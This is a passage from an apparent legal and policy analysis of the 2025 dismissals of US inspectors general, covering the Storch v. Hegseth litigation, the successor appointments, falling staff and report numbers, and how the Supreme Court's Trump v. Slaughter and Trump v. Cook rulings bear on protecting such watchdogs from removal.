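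The plaintiffs, who had been legally entitled to 30 days' notice, asked for emergency relief on February 14, but Judge Ana Reyes granted none and set a timetable for written arguments. On March 6 she asked what harm an injunction would prevent if, once reinstated, they might serve for only 30 days and spend those days on leave. The plaintiffs eventually lost on this point. At the March 27 hearing she again questioned whether reinstatement made practical sense, but showed some sympathy for the argument that the president must follow the required procedure, according to Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al* (2025). She also said she was not comfortable letting Trump break the law without consequence.

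Meanwhile, Trump began nominating successors. In June, after a Senate committee advanced his nominee for Missal's post, the plaintiffs asked Reyes to rule quickly. The Senate had confirmed that nominee by the time Reyes ruled on September 24, eight months after the emails.

Reyes wrote, "President Trump violated the IGA. That much is obvious." But she refused to reinstate anyone. A plaintiff seeking an injunction must normally show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot later make good. Lost salary does not count, because the government can pay it afterwards. That left the lost chance to do the job during the notice period, and Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her conclusion that an "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm".

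Her second reason was that reinstatement would not last. Nobody disputed that the president could remove inspectors general. If she had reinstated the eight, Trump could have sent Congress a notice with reasons the same day and lawfully removed them a month later. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* quotes her as calling the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach". In other words, Trump had misused his removal power, and the plaintiffs had lost only the delay before they could be removed, not a right to keep their jobs.

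This reasoning accounts well for what the eight plaintiffs lost, but it leaves out the harm to others. The president must give the notice to Congress, and an abrupt removal also affects whistleblowers and unfinished investigations. Under the test, courts mainly consider harm to the person suing, and neither Congress nor any whistleblower was a plaintiff. A president who skips the notice can therefore remove an inspector general immediately, and at worst the government may owe back pay.

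Reyes found that Trump had violated the Act but did not decide whether the Act was constitutional. Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* reported her remark that precedents limiting the president's removal power were "on thin—and rapidly melting—ice". She put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* and left the claim for back pay undecided. In the opinion, she also praised the plaintiffs' careers and wrote that they "deserved better from their government".

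In *Walpin* the appeals court denied relief because the inspector general had no clear right to his job. The plaintiffs in *Storch* had a much stronger claim that the president had broken the statute, but the court in that case did not reinstate them either. Mark Greenblatt, the dismissed inspector general of the Interior Department, had not joined the suit. He took some comfort from the finding that the dismissals were unlawful and hoped it would prompt Congress to strengthen the law.

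The case resumed after the *Slaughter* decision. The two sides filed a joint report on July 13, 2026. A week later, Reyes set an August 3 deadline for requesting a conference on their planned motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide a case without a trial. She set the conference for the week of August 24. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket, updated on July 22, shows no decision on back pay. If the plaintiffs win and the court measures their loss by the 30 days of notice they should have had, each might recover only about a month's salary.

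### The successors

Trump was slow to fill the posts. Pasternak cites a count by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, which found more than 75 percent of presidentially appointed inspector general positions vacant in October 2025. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries* reports that after eight months Trump had not named nominees for most of the posts he emptied in January. Career officials ran the offices in the meantime. The 2022 law prevented him from installing a secretary's aide as acting head, as he had at the State Department in 2020. He could still replace one career official with another, and by September 2025 he had replaced the acting heads of three offices.

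The law is much looser about permanent appointments. Despite the rule that political affiliation must not count, nothing stops the president from nominating someone who works for the head of the agency. Trump did this several times:

- Cheryl Mason was senior adviser to the Secretary of Veterans Affairs, Doug Collins, from January to July 2025. She became the department's inspector general in August.
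- Christopher Fox was a senior adviser to the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard. In October 2025 the Senate confirmed him as the Intelligence Community's inspector general, a job that includes investigating her office.
- John Walk was senior adviser to the Secretary of Agriculture until he became that department's inspector general in January 2026. He had been a lawyer in Trump's White House during the first term.

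Of the first eight inspectors general Trump appointed after returning to office, six had held political or policy posts in one of his administrations. Pasternak says the only earlier appointment with a comparable conflict was in 1981. Two others drew different objections. Thomas March Bell, now inspector general at Health and Human Services, told senators at his confirmation hearing that he would "support the initiatives of President Trump" and of the department's secretary. Members of Congress also objected that he had left a Virginia state agency in 1997 over payments that the state's auditor found improper. Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, became the Labor Department's inspector general in January 2026. A month later, a Democratic senator filed a complaint that he appeared to be running for Congress again, which federal law forbids executive branch employees to do.

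Someone with a political background will not necessarily protect the president. Democrats had suspected O'Donnell of partiality, but he proved willing to fight Trump's appointees. Mason had spent much of her career at Veterans Affairs, where she chaired the board that hears veterans' appeals, and such experience can help an investigator. The Senate also had the chance to reject each of these nominees. But whistleblowers may not trust someone so close to the secretary, a problem Grassley raised in 2020 about Elliott and Akard.

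In May 2025, before Fox's appointment, a whistleblower filed a classified complaint with the Intelligence Community's inspector general. It accused Gabbard of handling intelligence for political reasons and reportedly concerned an intercepted conversation in which two foreign officials discussed Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law. The whistleblower's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, said Gabbard had delayed sharing the complaint with Congress by withholding the necessary security instructions. In February 2026, Fox wrote to the intelligence committees that the complaint did not meet the definition of an "urgent concern", but that he would give them at least some of the documents.

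Republican leaders accepted Gabbard's account, and the complaint's credibility remains in dispute. Fox had to decide whether an accusation against his former superior should go to Congress. He may have judged it correctly, but someone without that tie would have been easier to believe. In 2019 Atkinson, who had no such tie, received a similar complaint about the president and told Congress about it within weeks.

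### Later dismissals

Trump dismissed or replaced at least four more inspectors general between February and November 2025, including two acting ones. Three of the four had recently criticised their agency in public or in a letter to Congress, or were about to do so.

Paul Martin was the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development. The administration was dismantling the agency and had justified this partly by alleging that it monitored its spending badly. On February 10 Martin's office published a notice about $8.2 billion in humanitarian aid that the agency had committed but not yet spent. More than 90 percent of the staff of the agency's humanitarian bureau were on furlough or leave. Martin's office warned that the agency could no longer properly vet the groups receiving the money or monitor how they used it. Trump dismissed him the next day.

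René Rocque became acting inspector general at the Education Department after Trump dismissed Bruce. She opened a review of how large staff cuts were affecting the department. On May 23 she used the Act's procedure for refused requests to tell House committees that the department had spent six weeks delaying or refusing her requests for documents and interviews. On June 4 Trump replaced her, and he sent Congress a message naming Heidi Semann as her successor.

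Joe Allen was acting inspector general of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the large mortgage companies. The agency's director, William Pulte, had accused several of Trump's opponents of mortgage fraud and referred them to the Justice Department. Reuters reported that he had bypassed the inspector general in doing so. According to press reports that Pasternak cites, Allen gave prosecutors information about the matter and was preparing a letter to tell Congress that the agency was not cooperating with his office. Trump removed him in early November, before Allen sent the letter.

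The fourth was Parisa Salehi of the Export-Import Bank, whom Trump dismissed in October 2025. He again gave Congress neither proper notice nor reasons, about a month after Reyes had ruled that such dismissals violated the Act. The ruling evidently did little to deter him, at least in this case.

A removal one day after a critical notice is stronger evidence of retaliation than an email sent to 17 people at once. But timing cannot prove a motive, and Trump had already shown in January that he would dismiss inspectors general who had done nothing to provoke him. The Act relies on inspectors general to report problems to Congress or the public when the agency will not fix them. Martin, Rocque and Allen were doing that, and other inspectors general could see what happened to them.

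### The offices Trump left in place

An inspector general who stays in office can still be denied access to the agency's files. Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security inspector general, kept his post in the January 2025 dismissals. On March 2, 2026, he wrote to congressional committees that his department had "systematically obstructed" his office for months. By his account, it had revoked or refused access to at least eight databases, including systems that record immigration enforcement, border screening and airline passengers, and one used for counterintelligence. He said the refusals were impeding a criminal investigation "with national security implications".

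A month earlier, the department's general counsel, James Percival, had asked Cuffari's office for a list of its current audits and investigations and suggested that the Secretary could shut investigations down. The Secretary has that power over some subjects, but the department had closed off the databases without invoking it, so the committees learned of the lost access from Cuffari's letter.

In September 2025, White House budget officials also put pressure on the inspectors general by withholding funds from their coordinating council. Tammy Hull, the council's acting chair, warned congressional committees on September 27 that 28 inspector general websites would stop working on October 1 and that whistleblowers would lose the sites' anonymous online forms. The council furloughed 25 employees during the closure that followed.

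Two senior Republican senators, Grassley and Susan Collins, who chairs the Appropriations Committee, wrote to the budget office on September 30 to demand the council's money. The administration later released some of it. This request had more success than Grassley and Durbin's letter about the dismissals.

Hull was also the Postal Service's inspector general, the only one of the 70 with for-cause protection, so Trump could not easily dismiss Hull for writing to Congress about the council's funding. Such protection makes speaking out less risky, but it was not a precondition, since inspectors general without it, including Rocque and Cuffari, also complained to Congress.

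### Fewer staff and fewer reports

In July 2026 the Partnership for Public Service estimated that the average inspector general office in a cabinet department had shrunk by 19 percent since the end of 2024 (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*). In an earlier analysis of federal personnel data, Pasternak found a fall of about 12 percent across all the offices. The two figures cover different dates and offices, and the method of averaging may also explain some of the gap. If the Partnership gave each department equal weight, a steep fall in a small office such as the Treasury's would raise its figure for the average decline.

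Pasternak's figures for ten offices make it possible to compare departments where Trump dismissed the inspector general with those where he did not.

| Office of inspector general | On the senators' list of January 2025 dismissals | Staff in 2024 | Staff in 2026 | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treasury | Yes | 224 | 156 | 30.4% |
| Labor | Yes | 315 | 258 | 18.1% |
| Treasury, tax administration | Not listed separately | 799 | 662 | 17.1% |
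| Veterans Affairs | Yes | 1,179 | 990 | 16.0% |
| Interior | Yes | 280 | 236 | 15.7% |
| Defense | Yes | 1,874 | 1,616 | 13.8% |
| Agriculture | Yes | 423 | 366 | 13.5% |
| Justice | No | 574 | 500 | 12.9% |
| Health and Human Services | Yes | 1,544 | 1,359 | 12.0% |
| Homeland Security | No | 795 | 700 | 11.9% |

Staff at the seven offices marked "Yes" fell 14.7 percent, from 5,839 to 4,981. Staff at the Justice and Homeland Security offices, which kept their inspectors general, fell 12.3 percent, from 1,369 to 1,200. The difference of only 2.4 percentage points suggests that most of the losses would have happened without the January dismissals, as part of the administration's wider cuts to the federal workforce. Pasternak attributes the losses to early retirement and ordinary departures, with some firings.

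The comparison is rough because two offices make a small control group, and the dismissals could have encouraged people to leave offices where the inspector general stayed. The tax administration office, which the senators did not list, also lost more of its staff than most of the others. But the figures do not support blaming the dismissals for most of the staff losses.

Inspectors general have also published fewer reports. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) compares the output of the cabinet departments' inspectors general in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year, from October 2025 to March 2026, with the same months in 2020 to 2024. On average, the offices published 15 percent fewer audits and about a quarter fewer investigative reports. According to Katz and Alms, offices also cancelled reports and deleted web pages.

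Audits fell about as much as one would expect from offices that had lost between an eighth and a fifth of their staff. A long government shutdown also took up the first six weeks of that period and probably delayed some work. Investigative reports fell by more than staff numbers did, and this drop is the most likely to reflect a change in leadership, because the head of an office has considerable choice over which investigations to open and which to drop. Acting heads might have become more cautious after seeing what happened to Rocque, and new appointees might have had different priorities. An average across all the departments cannot distinguish these explanations, and a count of reports does not measure how important the missing ones would have been.

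Some people inside the system disagree that it is in decline. In July 2026, the month of Newhouse's article, the same publication quoted an acting inspector general who called this "the best time to be in the inspector general community" because of the administration's interest in fraud. Several inspectors general said they were trying to prevent fraud rather than respond to it. This makes sense, since stopping an improper payment usually costs less than recovering it, and an office that focuses on prevention may save more money even if it publishes fewer reports. Fighting fraud was also one of the reasons Congress created inspectors general.

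Outsiders, such as contractors and people who claim benefits, commit most fraud against the government. A president and an inspector general can easily agree on pursuing them. An inspector general's office could do this work well and never investigate an order from the president or a cabinet secretary.

The Defense Department inspector general's office offers better evidence that the system still works. On December 2, 2025, ten months after Storch's dismissal, it completed a report on Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth's use of Signal, a commercial messaging app. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon IG’s Findings on Signalgate* quotes the main finding, which was that Hegseth used a personal phone to send the number of US aircraft and the times of their strikes in Yemen over an unapproved network, about two to four hours before the attack. The office concluded that such messages could endanger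 personnel and missions. In June 2026 the office, by then renamed the Department of War Office of Inspector General (2026), began coordinating legally required oversight of a military operation called Epic Fury, and in July it published an investigation of the Navy's auditor general.

Career investigators had completed a critical report on their own department's head after the president dismissed their boss. Unlike investigators of a secret programme, they had the advantage that the Signal messages were already public, because an official had accidentally added a journalist to the chat, and that members of Congress were waiting for the result.

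## The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the power to dismiss officials

Judge Reyes put the inspectors general's lawsuit, *Storch v. Hegseth*, on hold because the Supreme Court was about to decide how far Congress may limit the president's power to dismiss officials. The Court ruled on June 29, 2026, in a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a five-member body that enforces competition and consumer protection law. A 1914 statute allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without alleging any of these, and told her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

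In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down this for-cause protection by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that officials who exercise the president's power must be removable by the president at will. None of the opinions mentions inspectors general, but the majority's reasoning limits how Congress could protect them and puts even the 30-day notice requirement in doubt.

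### The argument for presidential control

The unitary executive theory starts from the first sentence of Article II of the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in "a President of the United States of America". If all of that power belongs to the president, everyone else who uses it does so on the president's behalf. An official who could use it against the president's wishes, and whom the president could not dismiss, would in effect hold part of it.

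Article II also requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". No president can execute the laws alone. Supporters of the theory argue that it is unfair to hold a president responsible for how subordinates do this work if he cannot dismiss those he no longer trusts.

Roberts drew much of his case from the founding period. In the 1780s most state governors could act only with the consent of a council, but the drafters of the Constitution chose a single president, partly to prevent abuse. Alexander Hamilton argued that when several people share executive power, they can blame each other and the public cannot tell who is at fault. James Wilson, another delegate to the Constitutional Convention, said that having more than one person in charge "oftener serves to cover, than prevent malpractices". On this view, protecting an official from dismissal makes misconduct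 harder to punish, because voters cannot remove that official and the president can disclaim responsibility.

The First Congress debated the power to remove officials in 1789, while creating a Department of Foreign Affairs. Some members thought the Senate had to consent to removals because it consented to appointments. Others thought Congress could choose a rule for each office. James Madison argued that the Constitution already gave the power to the president. He said a "chain of dependence" would connect the lowest officers to the president, and the president to the community, only if the president could remove officers.

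The draft bill stated that the department's secretary was "to be removable by the President". Madison's side persuaded the House to delete those words because they might suggest that Congress was granting the power. The final law instead specified who would keep the department's papers whenever the president removed the secretary, which implied that the president already had the power. Congress soon did the same for the War and Treasury Departments. Lawyers call this episode the Decision of 1789, and the Supreme Court treated it as settling what the Constitution means.

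### The replies from text, history and practice

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered each of these points in dissent. The Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, a power it gives to Congress. Congress also creates the offices the president fills, and the Senate must consent to senior appointments. Because the power to appoint is limited, Sotomayor saw no reason to infer an unlimited power to remove. She added that the clause about faithful execution imposes a duty on the president rather than granting a power.

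She also argued that having a single president does not settle who controls removals. Hamilton favoured a single president, yet he wrote in *The Federalist*, the essays defending the proposed Constitution, that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint" officers. Roberts replied that scholars still debate whether "displace" meant "remove" or "replace", and that Hamilton had accepted the president's removal power by 1793.

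The two sides disagreed most sharply about what the First Congress decided. According to Sotomayor, it decided only that the president could remove officers without the Senate's consent. Nobody proposed a law limiting the president's reasons, so the House never voted on whether Congress could pass one. She quoted Saikrishna Prakash, a legal scholar whose work the majority also cited, who concluded in 2006 that the decision "did not endorse the view that Congress lacked authority" to modify the power. Roberts answered that the two questions are the same, because if the Constitution gives the president the removal power, Congress can no more limit it than it can limit the pardon power.

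Later practice favours the dissent. In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railways and allowed the president to remove its members only for cause. It used the same model for dozens of other bodies, and more than a dozen presidents accepted them without a veto. Roberts replied that practice cannot make an unconstitutional arrangement constitutional. In 1983, for example, the Court struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a law, although Congress had written it into nearly 300 provisions over 50 years.

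The majority cannot point to any words in the Constitution, or to a vote in 1789, that forbid Congress to require a good reason for removing an official, and the dissent has few early examples of Congress requiring one. Its best example is the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which managed the national debt. The president could not dismiss two of its five members, the vice president and the chief justice, from their main offices, but he could dismiss the other three, who were cabinet secretaries, at will. The founding generation seems to have settled the Senate's role in removals and left the rest to later argument. The majority's conclusion therefore depends heavily on its view that unity and accountability matter more than the stability and impartiality that protected officials can provide.

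### From *Myers* to the interim orders of 2025

The Court's first major ruling on the subject, *Myers v. United States*, came in 1926. President Woodrow Wilson had dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 statute required. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote that the president must be able to remove those "for whom he can not continue to be responsible". Because the statute required Senate consent, the Court did not have to rule on laws that only require a good reason for a dismissal, but Taft's language was broad enough to imply that those laws were unconstitutional too.

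Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Court unanimously upheld such a law. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Court held that Congress could protect FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause because the agency exercised "no part of the executive power". The FTC helped Congress by investigating and reporting, and it helped the courts by recommending remedies in competition cases. The Court called the agency's other work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial".

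The ruling most useful to internal watchdogs is *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), which concerned an independent counsel who investigated allegations of crime by senior executive officials. By seven votes to one, the Court upheld a rule that the counsel could be removed only for cause. It asked whether the rule interfered with the president's ability to do his constitutional job, and found that he kept enough control. *Morrison* therefore allowed Congress to protect an official whose work, investigating and prosecuting, was executive by almost anyone's definition.

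The Court then moved towards greater presidential control. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), it rejected two layers of protection, in which the president needed cause to remove the only people who could remove an official, and those people also needed cause to remove the official. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it rejected for-cause protection for the single head of an agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court by then recognised only two exceptions to at-will removal, one for expert bodies with several members and no substantial executive power, and another for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority.

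In 2025 Trump dismissed dozens of members of independent commissions, and members of at least eight agencies sued. Two early plaintiffs were Gwynne Wilcox of the National Labor Relations Board and Cathy Harris of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals. District judges kept both in office. A panel of the appeals court in Washington paused those rulings, and the full court voted seven to four to restore them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*.

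The Supreme Court then let the dismissals stand while the lawsuits continued, because it thought the government was likely to show that the labour board exercised considerable executive power. Kagan objected in dissent that the order let the president overrule *Humphrey's* "by fiat". The Court later did the same in Slaughter's case, although *Humphrey's* concerned the same commission she served on.

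### What the Court decided in *Slaughter*

Roberts began with the FTC's current powers under about 80 statutes. The commission writes rules with the force of law, and it can decide whether a company has broken them and order the company to comply. It also sues on behalf of the United States in federal court, where it has won penalties in the billions of dollars. The Supreme Court held that all these powers are executive, so Slaughter was the president's subordinate and he could end her term early.

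The Court kept one part of *Humphrey's*, the observation that the president's removal power need not cover an agency that uses no executive power. "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it," Roberts wrote. He argued that judges had never been able to say which agencies the precedent covered, and that Congress's long reliance on it was no reason to keep it, because Congress had no right to rely on a power that belonged to the president.

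Slaughter argued, as a fallback, that courts should ask only whether Congress had acted reasonably in limiting removals. Roberts said this test would not limit Congress at all, because Congress could use the same reasoning to shield the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency, the Commerce Department and most of the Justice Department.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but warned about its effects. Congress gave independent commissions broad powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed no president would control them. Presidents now control those powers as well. Gorsuch imagined a business out of favour with the White House that might survive an investigation by one agency, then face a new rule from a second and a prosecution from a third. Congress cannot easily take the powers back because a president would probably veto the attempt. Gorsuch wanted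 the Court to enforce other constitutional limits, such as those on how much lawmaking power Congress can hand to agencies.

Sotomayor thought the ruling turned a duty to execute the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws". She also pointed out that other safeguards depend on protection from removal. Limiting each party to three of five commissioners achieves little if the president can dismiss everyone from the opposing party. After the dismissals and departures of 2025, the FTC had only two members.

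Gorsuch's concern applies directly to internal watchdogs, because *Slaughter* increased the powers a president controls, and so what watchdogs have to check, while making it harder to protect them from dismissal. Roberts could answer that elections, Congress and the courts check the president, and he cited three earlier rulings against presidents to show that the office is not "all powerful". But voters cannot punish misconduct they do not know about. In a passage the majority quotes, Hamilton wrote that one of the people's safeguards is the opportunity to discover misconduct by those they trust. In a secret programme, that opportunity may depend on an insider whom the president can dismiss.

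### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, stay in office while she challenged her dismissal. The vote was five to four, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 William Pulte, the housing official whose conduct Joe Allen's office had been looking into, publicly accused Cook of mortgage fraud. Trump called for her resignation within half an hour and announced her dismissal five days later.

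The majority relied on history to distinguish the Federal Reserve from the FTC. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816, and kept both largely free of presidential control. The First Bank's directors answered only to private stockholders, as did 20 of the Second Bank's 25. The founders feared that even a suspicion of political interference would destroy confidence in the currency. The Court reasoned that the Federal Reserve continues this tradition, although its powers are much greater than those of the early banks. The government had made the distinction easier to draw by not contesting the Federal Reserve's protection against dismissals.

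Only Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the protection itself was unconstitutional. He wrote that the early banks were corporations with no sovereign power, while the Federal Reserve's board regulates much of the economy. The ABA Journal reported that Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, thought it premature to rule. Sotomayor joined the majority in *Cook*, but in her *Slaughter* dissent she asked why a principle about keeping politics out of government functions should apply only to money.

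Inspectors general would struggle to claim a similar history, because Congress created the modern office in the 1970s. The nearest official in 1789 was probably the Comptroller of the Treasury, who settled the government's accounts. Madison thought the job resembled a judge's and that its holder perhaps should not serve at the president's pleasure. As president, Thomas Jefferson declared that he had no right to interfere in the Comptroller's decisions. But Roberts noted in *Slaughter* that Madison proposed a fixed term "unless sooner removed by the President". The example is better evidence of a custom of leaving auditors alone than of a legal bar on dismissing them.

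In *Cook*, the Supreme Court also held that the president had to tell Cook what evidence he had against her, and give her a way to respond and a deadline, before removing her. It left open whether the mortgage allegations could justify removal. The Court based these procedural rights on her fixed term and for-cause protection together, and said they do not extend to officers whom the president can remove at will. Nearly all inspectors general therefore gain nothing from this part of the ruling.

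### What *Slaughter* left open

Roberts declined to define executive power, because the FTC's work fell so clearly within it. In a part of the opinion that Thomas did not join, he wrote that not every office Congress creates comes with executive power. For this he cited *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 decision about the Federal Election Commission. Congressional leaders had appointed some of that commission's members.

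In *Buckley*, the Court allowed members whom Congress had chosen for that commission to gather information and report on it, because Congress could have given such tasks to one of its own committees. It did not allow them to bring lawsuits to enforce the law, because a lawsuit is "the ultimate remedy for a breach of the law" and the Constitution gives the president the duty to see that the laws are executed. In *Slaughter*, the Court repeated this contrast between powers "of an investigative and informative nature" and the power to seek a court order.

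It is unclear how much room this leaves. The organisations Roberts listed as having no executive power were the Boy Scouts, a society of florists and Georgetown University, which hold charters from Congress but do not oversee the government. In another part of the opinion, which Thomas joined, Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions" but may not "foist those agencies upon the President". An audit body that belongs to Congress, such as the GAO, easily fits the permitted category. A watchdog inside a department is harder to place. The same uncertainty affects the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose dismissed members went to court in the *LeBlanc* case.

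The majority also did not decide whether Congress can still protect inferior officers. An 1886 ruling, *United States v. Perkins*, let Congress limit the removal of an inferior officer appointed by a department's head, and *Slaughter* did not overrule either that case or *Morrison*. But Sotomayor doubted that the majority's logic stops at senior officials, since Madison's chain was supposed to reach the lowest officers. The Congressional Research Service says the ruling may also raise the question of whether the president can personally remove someone appointed by a department's head. Under the traditional rule, whoever appoints an officer also removes them. Without that rule, the president could dismiss the Defense Intelligence Agency's inspector general without going through the agency's director.

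At the oral argument, according to Sotomayor, the government did not deny that its reasoning extended to inferior officers and perhaps to career staff. Gorsuch noted that statutes still give ordinary staff considerable protection, except in certain jobs that involve policy or confidential advice. A 2026 regulation extended that exception to tens of thousands more positions. An inspector general's career investigators can continue an inquiry after the president dismisses their boss, as they did with the Signal report, only if they keep their own jobs.

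### Do inspectors general use executive power?

If inspectors general use no executive power, *Slaughter* leaves Congress free to give them for-cause protection. The FTC's powers offer a useful comparison.

| Power | Federal Trade Commission | Inspector general under the 1978 Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make rules that bind the public | Yes | No |
| Judge cases and order companies to comply | Yes | No |
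| Sue for penalties on behalf of the United States | Yes | No; reports suspected crimes to the attorney general |
| Demand documents from private parties | Yes | Yes; a court can enforce the subpoena |
| Make arrests and seek search warrants | No | Many offices, under powers the attorney general grants |
| Investigate and report to Congress | Yes | Yes |

An inspector general has none of the three powers that decided Slaughter's case. Inspectors general mostly examine the government itself, and their recommendations are not binding. A defender of for-cause protection could argue that this work is the investigating and informing that *Buckley* described. Issuing subpoenas does not change that, because congressional committees issue them too. Inspectors general's reports to Congress help it decide what to fund and what laws to pass.

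The case against protecting inspectors general from dismissal begins with the majority's criticism of *Humphrey's*, in which the Supreme Court described investigative and prosecutorial powers as "quintessentially executive". The Court also wrote that an agency uses executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions "against private parties", as an inspector general does when subpoenaing a contractor or a bank. Arrests and search warrants go well beyond anything a committee of Congress could delegate. Inspectors general also work inside departments, under the general supervision of officials who answer to the president. Roberts's summary of the holding covers everyone within the president's "general administrative control", which seems to include inspectors general.

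The second argument is stronger for inspectors general as they now exist. A court could hardly treat an office with armed agents as a mere aid to Congress. It might decide differently about an official who could only read government files, interview government employees and write reports, but even that is uncertain. Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the bodies whose independence *Slaughter* threatens, and the majority offered no assurance that it was safe.

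This leaves *Morrison*, in which the Court allowed Congress to limit the dismissal of an independent counsel. An inspector general is also an inferior officer who investigates the executive branch, but has less power because the counsel could prosecute. Congress should therefore be able to protect an inspector general too.

But the Court has since narrowed the exception to officers with limited duties and no administrative authority. The independent counsel handled particular allegations, while the Defense Department's inspector general runs a permanent office of about 1,600 people. *Perkins* also applies less clearly to the 35 inspectors general whom the president appoints, because it concerned an officer appointed by a department's head. In *Myers*, the Court held that the president could freely remove an officer he had appointed with the Senate's consent, even though that officer was a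 city postmaster, far from the top of the government. The inspectors general whom agency heads appoint, including those at the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Securities and Exchange Commission, therefore have a better claim to protection than those at Defense or the CIA.

Even the Postal Service's inspector general may lose the office's existing for-cause protection. By statute, the president can also dismiss the postal governors only for cause, which creates the two layers of protection that the Supreme Court rejected in *Free Enterprise Fund*. A court could remove one layer by letting the president dismiss the governors at will. The inspector general would then remain protected only if the courts keep the exception for inferior officers.

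### Is the notice requirement a limit on removal?

The notice requirement is weaker than for-cause protection and easier to defend. The president still chooses whom to remove and why, and Congress cannot block a removal by refusing consent, as the Senate could under the statute in *Myers*. Defenders can therefore describe the requirement as a procedure for using the removal power.

The history Roberts relies on offers some support for requiring notice to Congress, a short handover and a list of unfinished investigations. The 1789 law on the Department of Foreign Affairs provided for the custody of the department's papers after a removal. Even a Congress that thought the removal power belonged entirely to the president could make rules to keep a removal from disrupting the department's work, and these requirements serve a similar purpose.

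The government's lawyers can reply that the 1789 law did not delay anyone's departure, whereas the notice requirement keeps in office an official the president has decided to dismiss. Roberts wrote that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle" a president with officials "with whom he cannot work", and he made no exception for a delay of a month. In *Cook* the Supreme Court said that the president may dismiss an official without protection "at any time for any reason", and a waiting period contradicts "at any time".

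Slaughter claimed that Congress could reasonably let a president remove some officers "only for certain causes and through certain processes". The Court rejected her test as a whole, so a lawyer for the president could argue that it rejected required processes as well as required causes. The ruling is better read more narrowly, because the case concerned a list of permitted causes and Roberts's examples were of agencies that Congress might take out of the president's control altogether. Requiring a month's notice limits that control far less.

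The Congressional Research Service points out that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work. This supports the notice requirement less than it may seem to, because the requirement binds the president personally and concerns a power that the majority believes Congress cannot regulate.

A court could also rule on each part of the requirement separately. The duty to give Congress reasons has the best chance of surviving because it doesn't limit the president's choice. The 30-day wait is more vulnerable. The 2022 limits on leave are the most vulnerable, because they can force a president to keep an inspector general at work after deciding to dismiss them. When the Court finds one part of a statute unconstitutional, it usually tries to leave the rest in force. If it struck down the wait and kept the duty to explain, Congress would still learn why a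 president had removed an inspector general, but only after the removal.

*Storch v. Hegseth* could produce the first answer on whether the notice requirement is constitutional. Reyes has already found that Trump broke the requirement, but she can award the dismissed inspectors general back pay for that breach only if she rejects the government's argument that the requirement is unconstitutional.

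## The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

*Slaughter* left open whether Congress may protect officials who only investigate and report. The members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews counterterrorism programmes, fit that description better than any inspector general, because they have no armed agents and cannot issue subpoenas. In January 2025 Trump dismissed three of them, and two sued.

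### From the White House to an independent agency

The idea for the board came from the 9/11 Commission, which Congress and President George W. Bush set up to investigate the attacks of September 11, 2001. In its July 2004 report, the commission said that the public had given the government enormous authority to fight terrorism, and that this shift of power called for "an enhanced system of checks and balances", including a board within the executive branch to oversee the government's commitment to civil liberties. In his ruling on the dismissals, *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025), Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts how Congress responded.

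Congress created the board later in 2004, but put it inside the Executive Office of the President. The statute placed the board under the president's "general supervision", and all five members served "at the pleasure of the President". Only the chair and vice chair needed the Senate's consent. This arrangement had some merit, since a president may listen more readily to advisers he chose, and they may hear of a programme early enough to change it.

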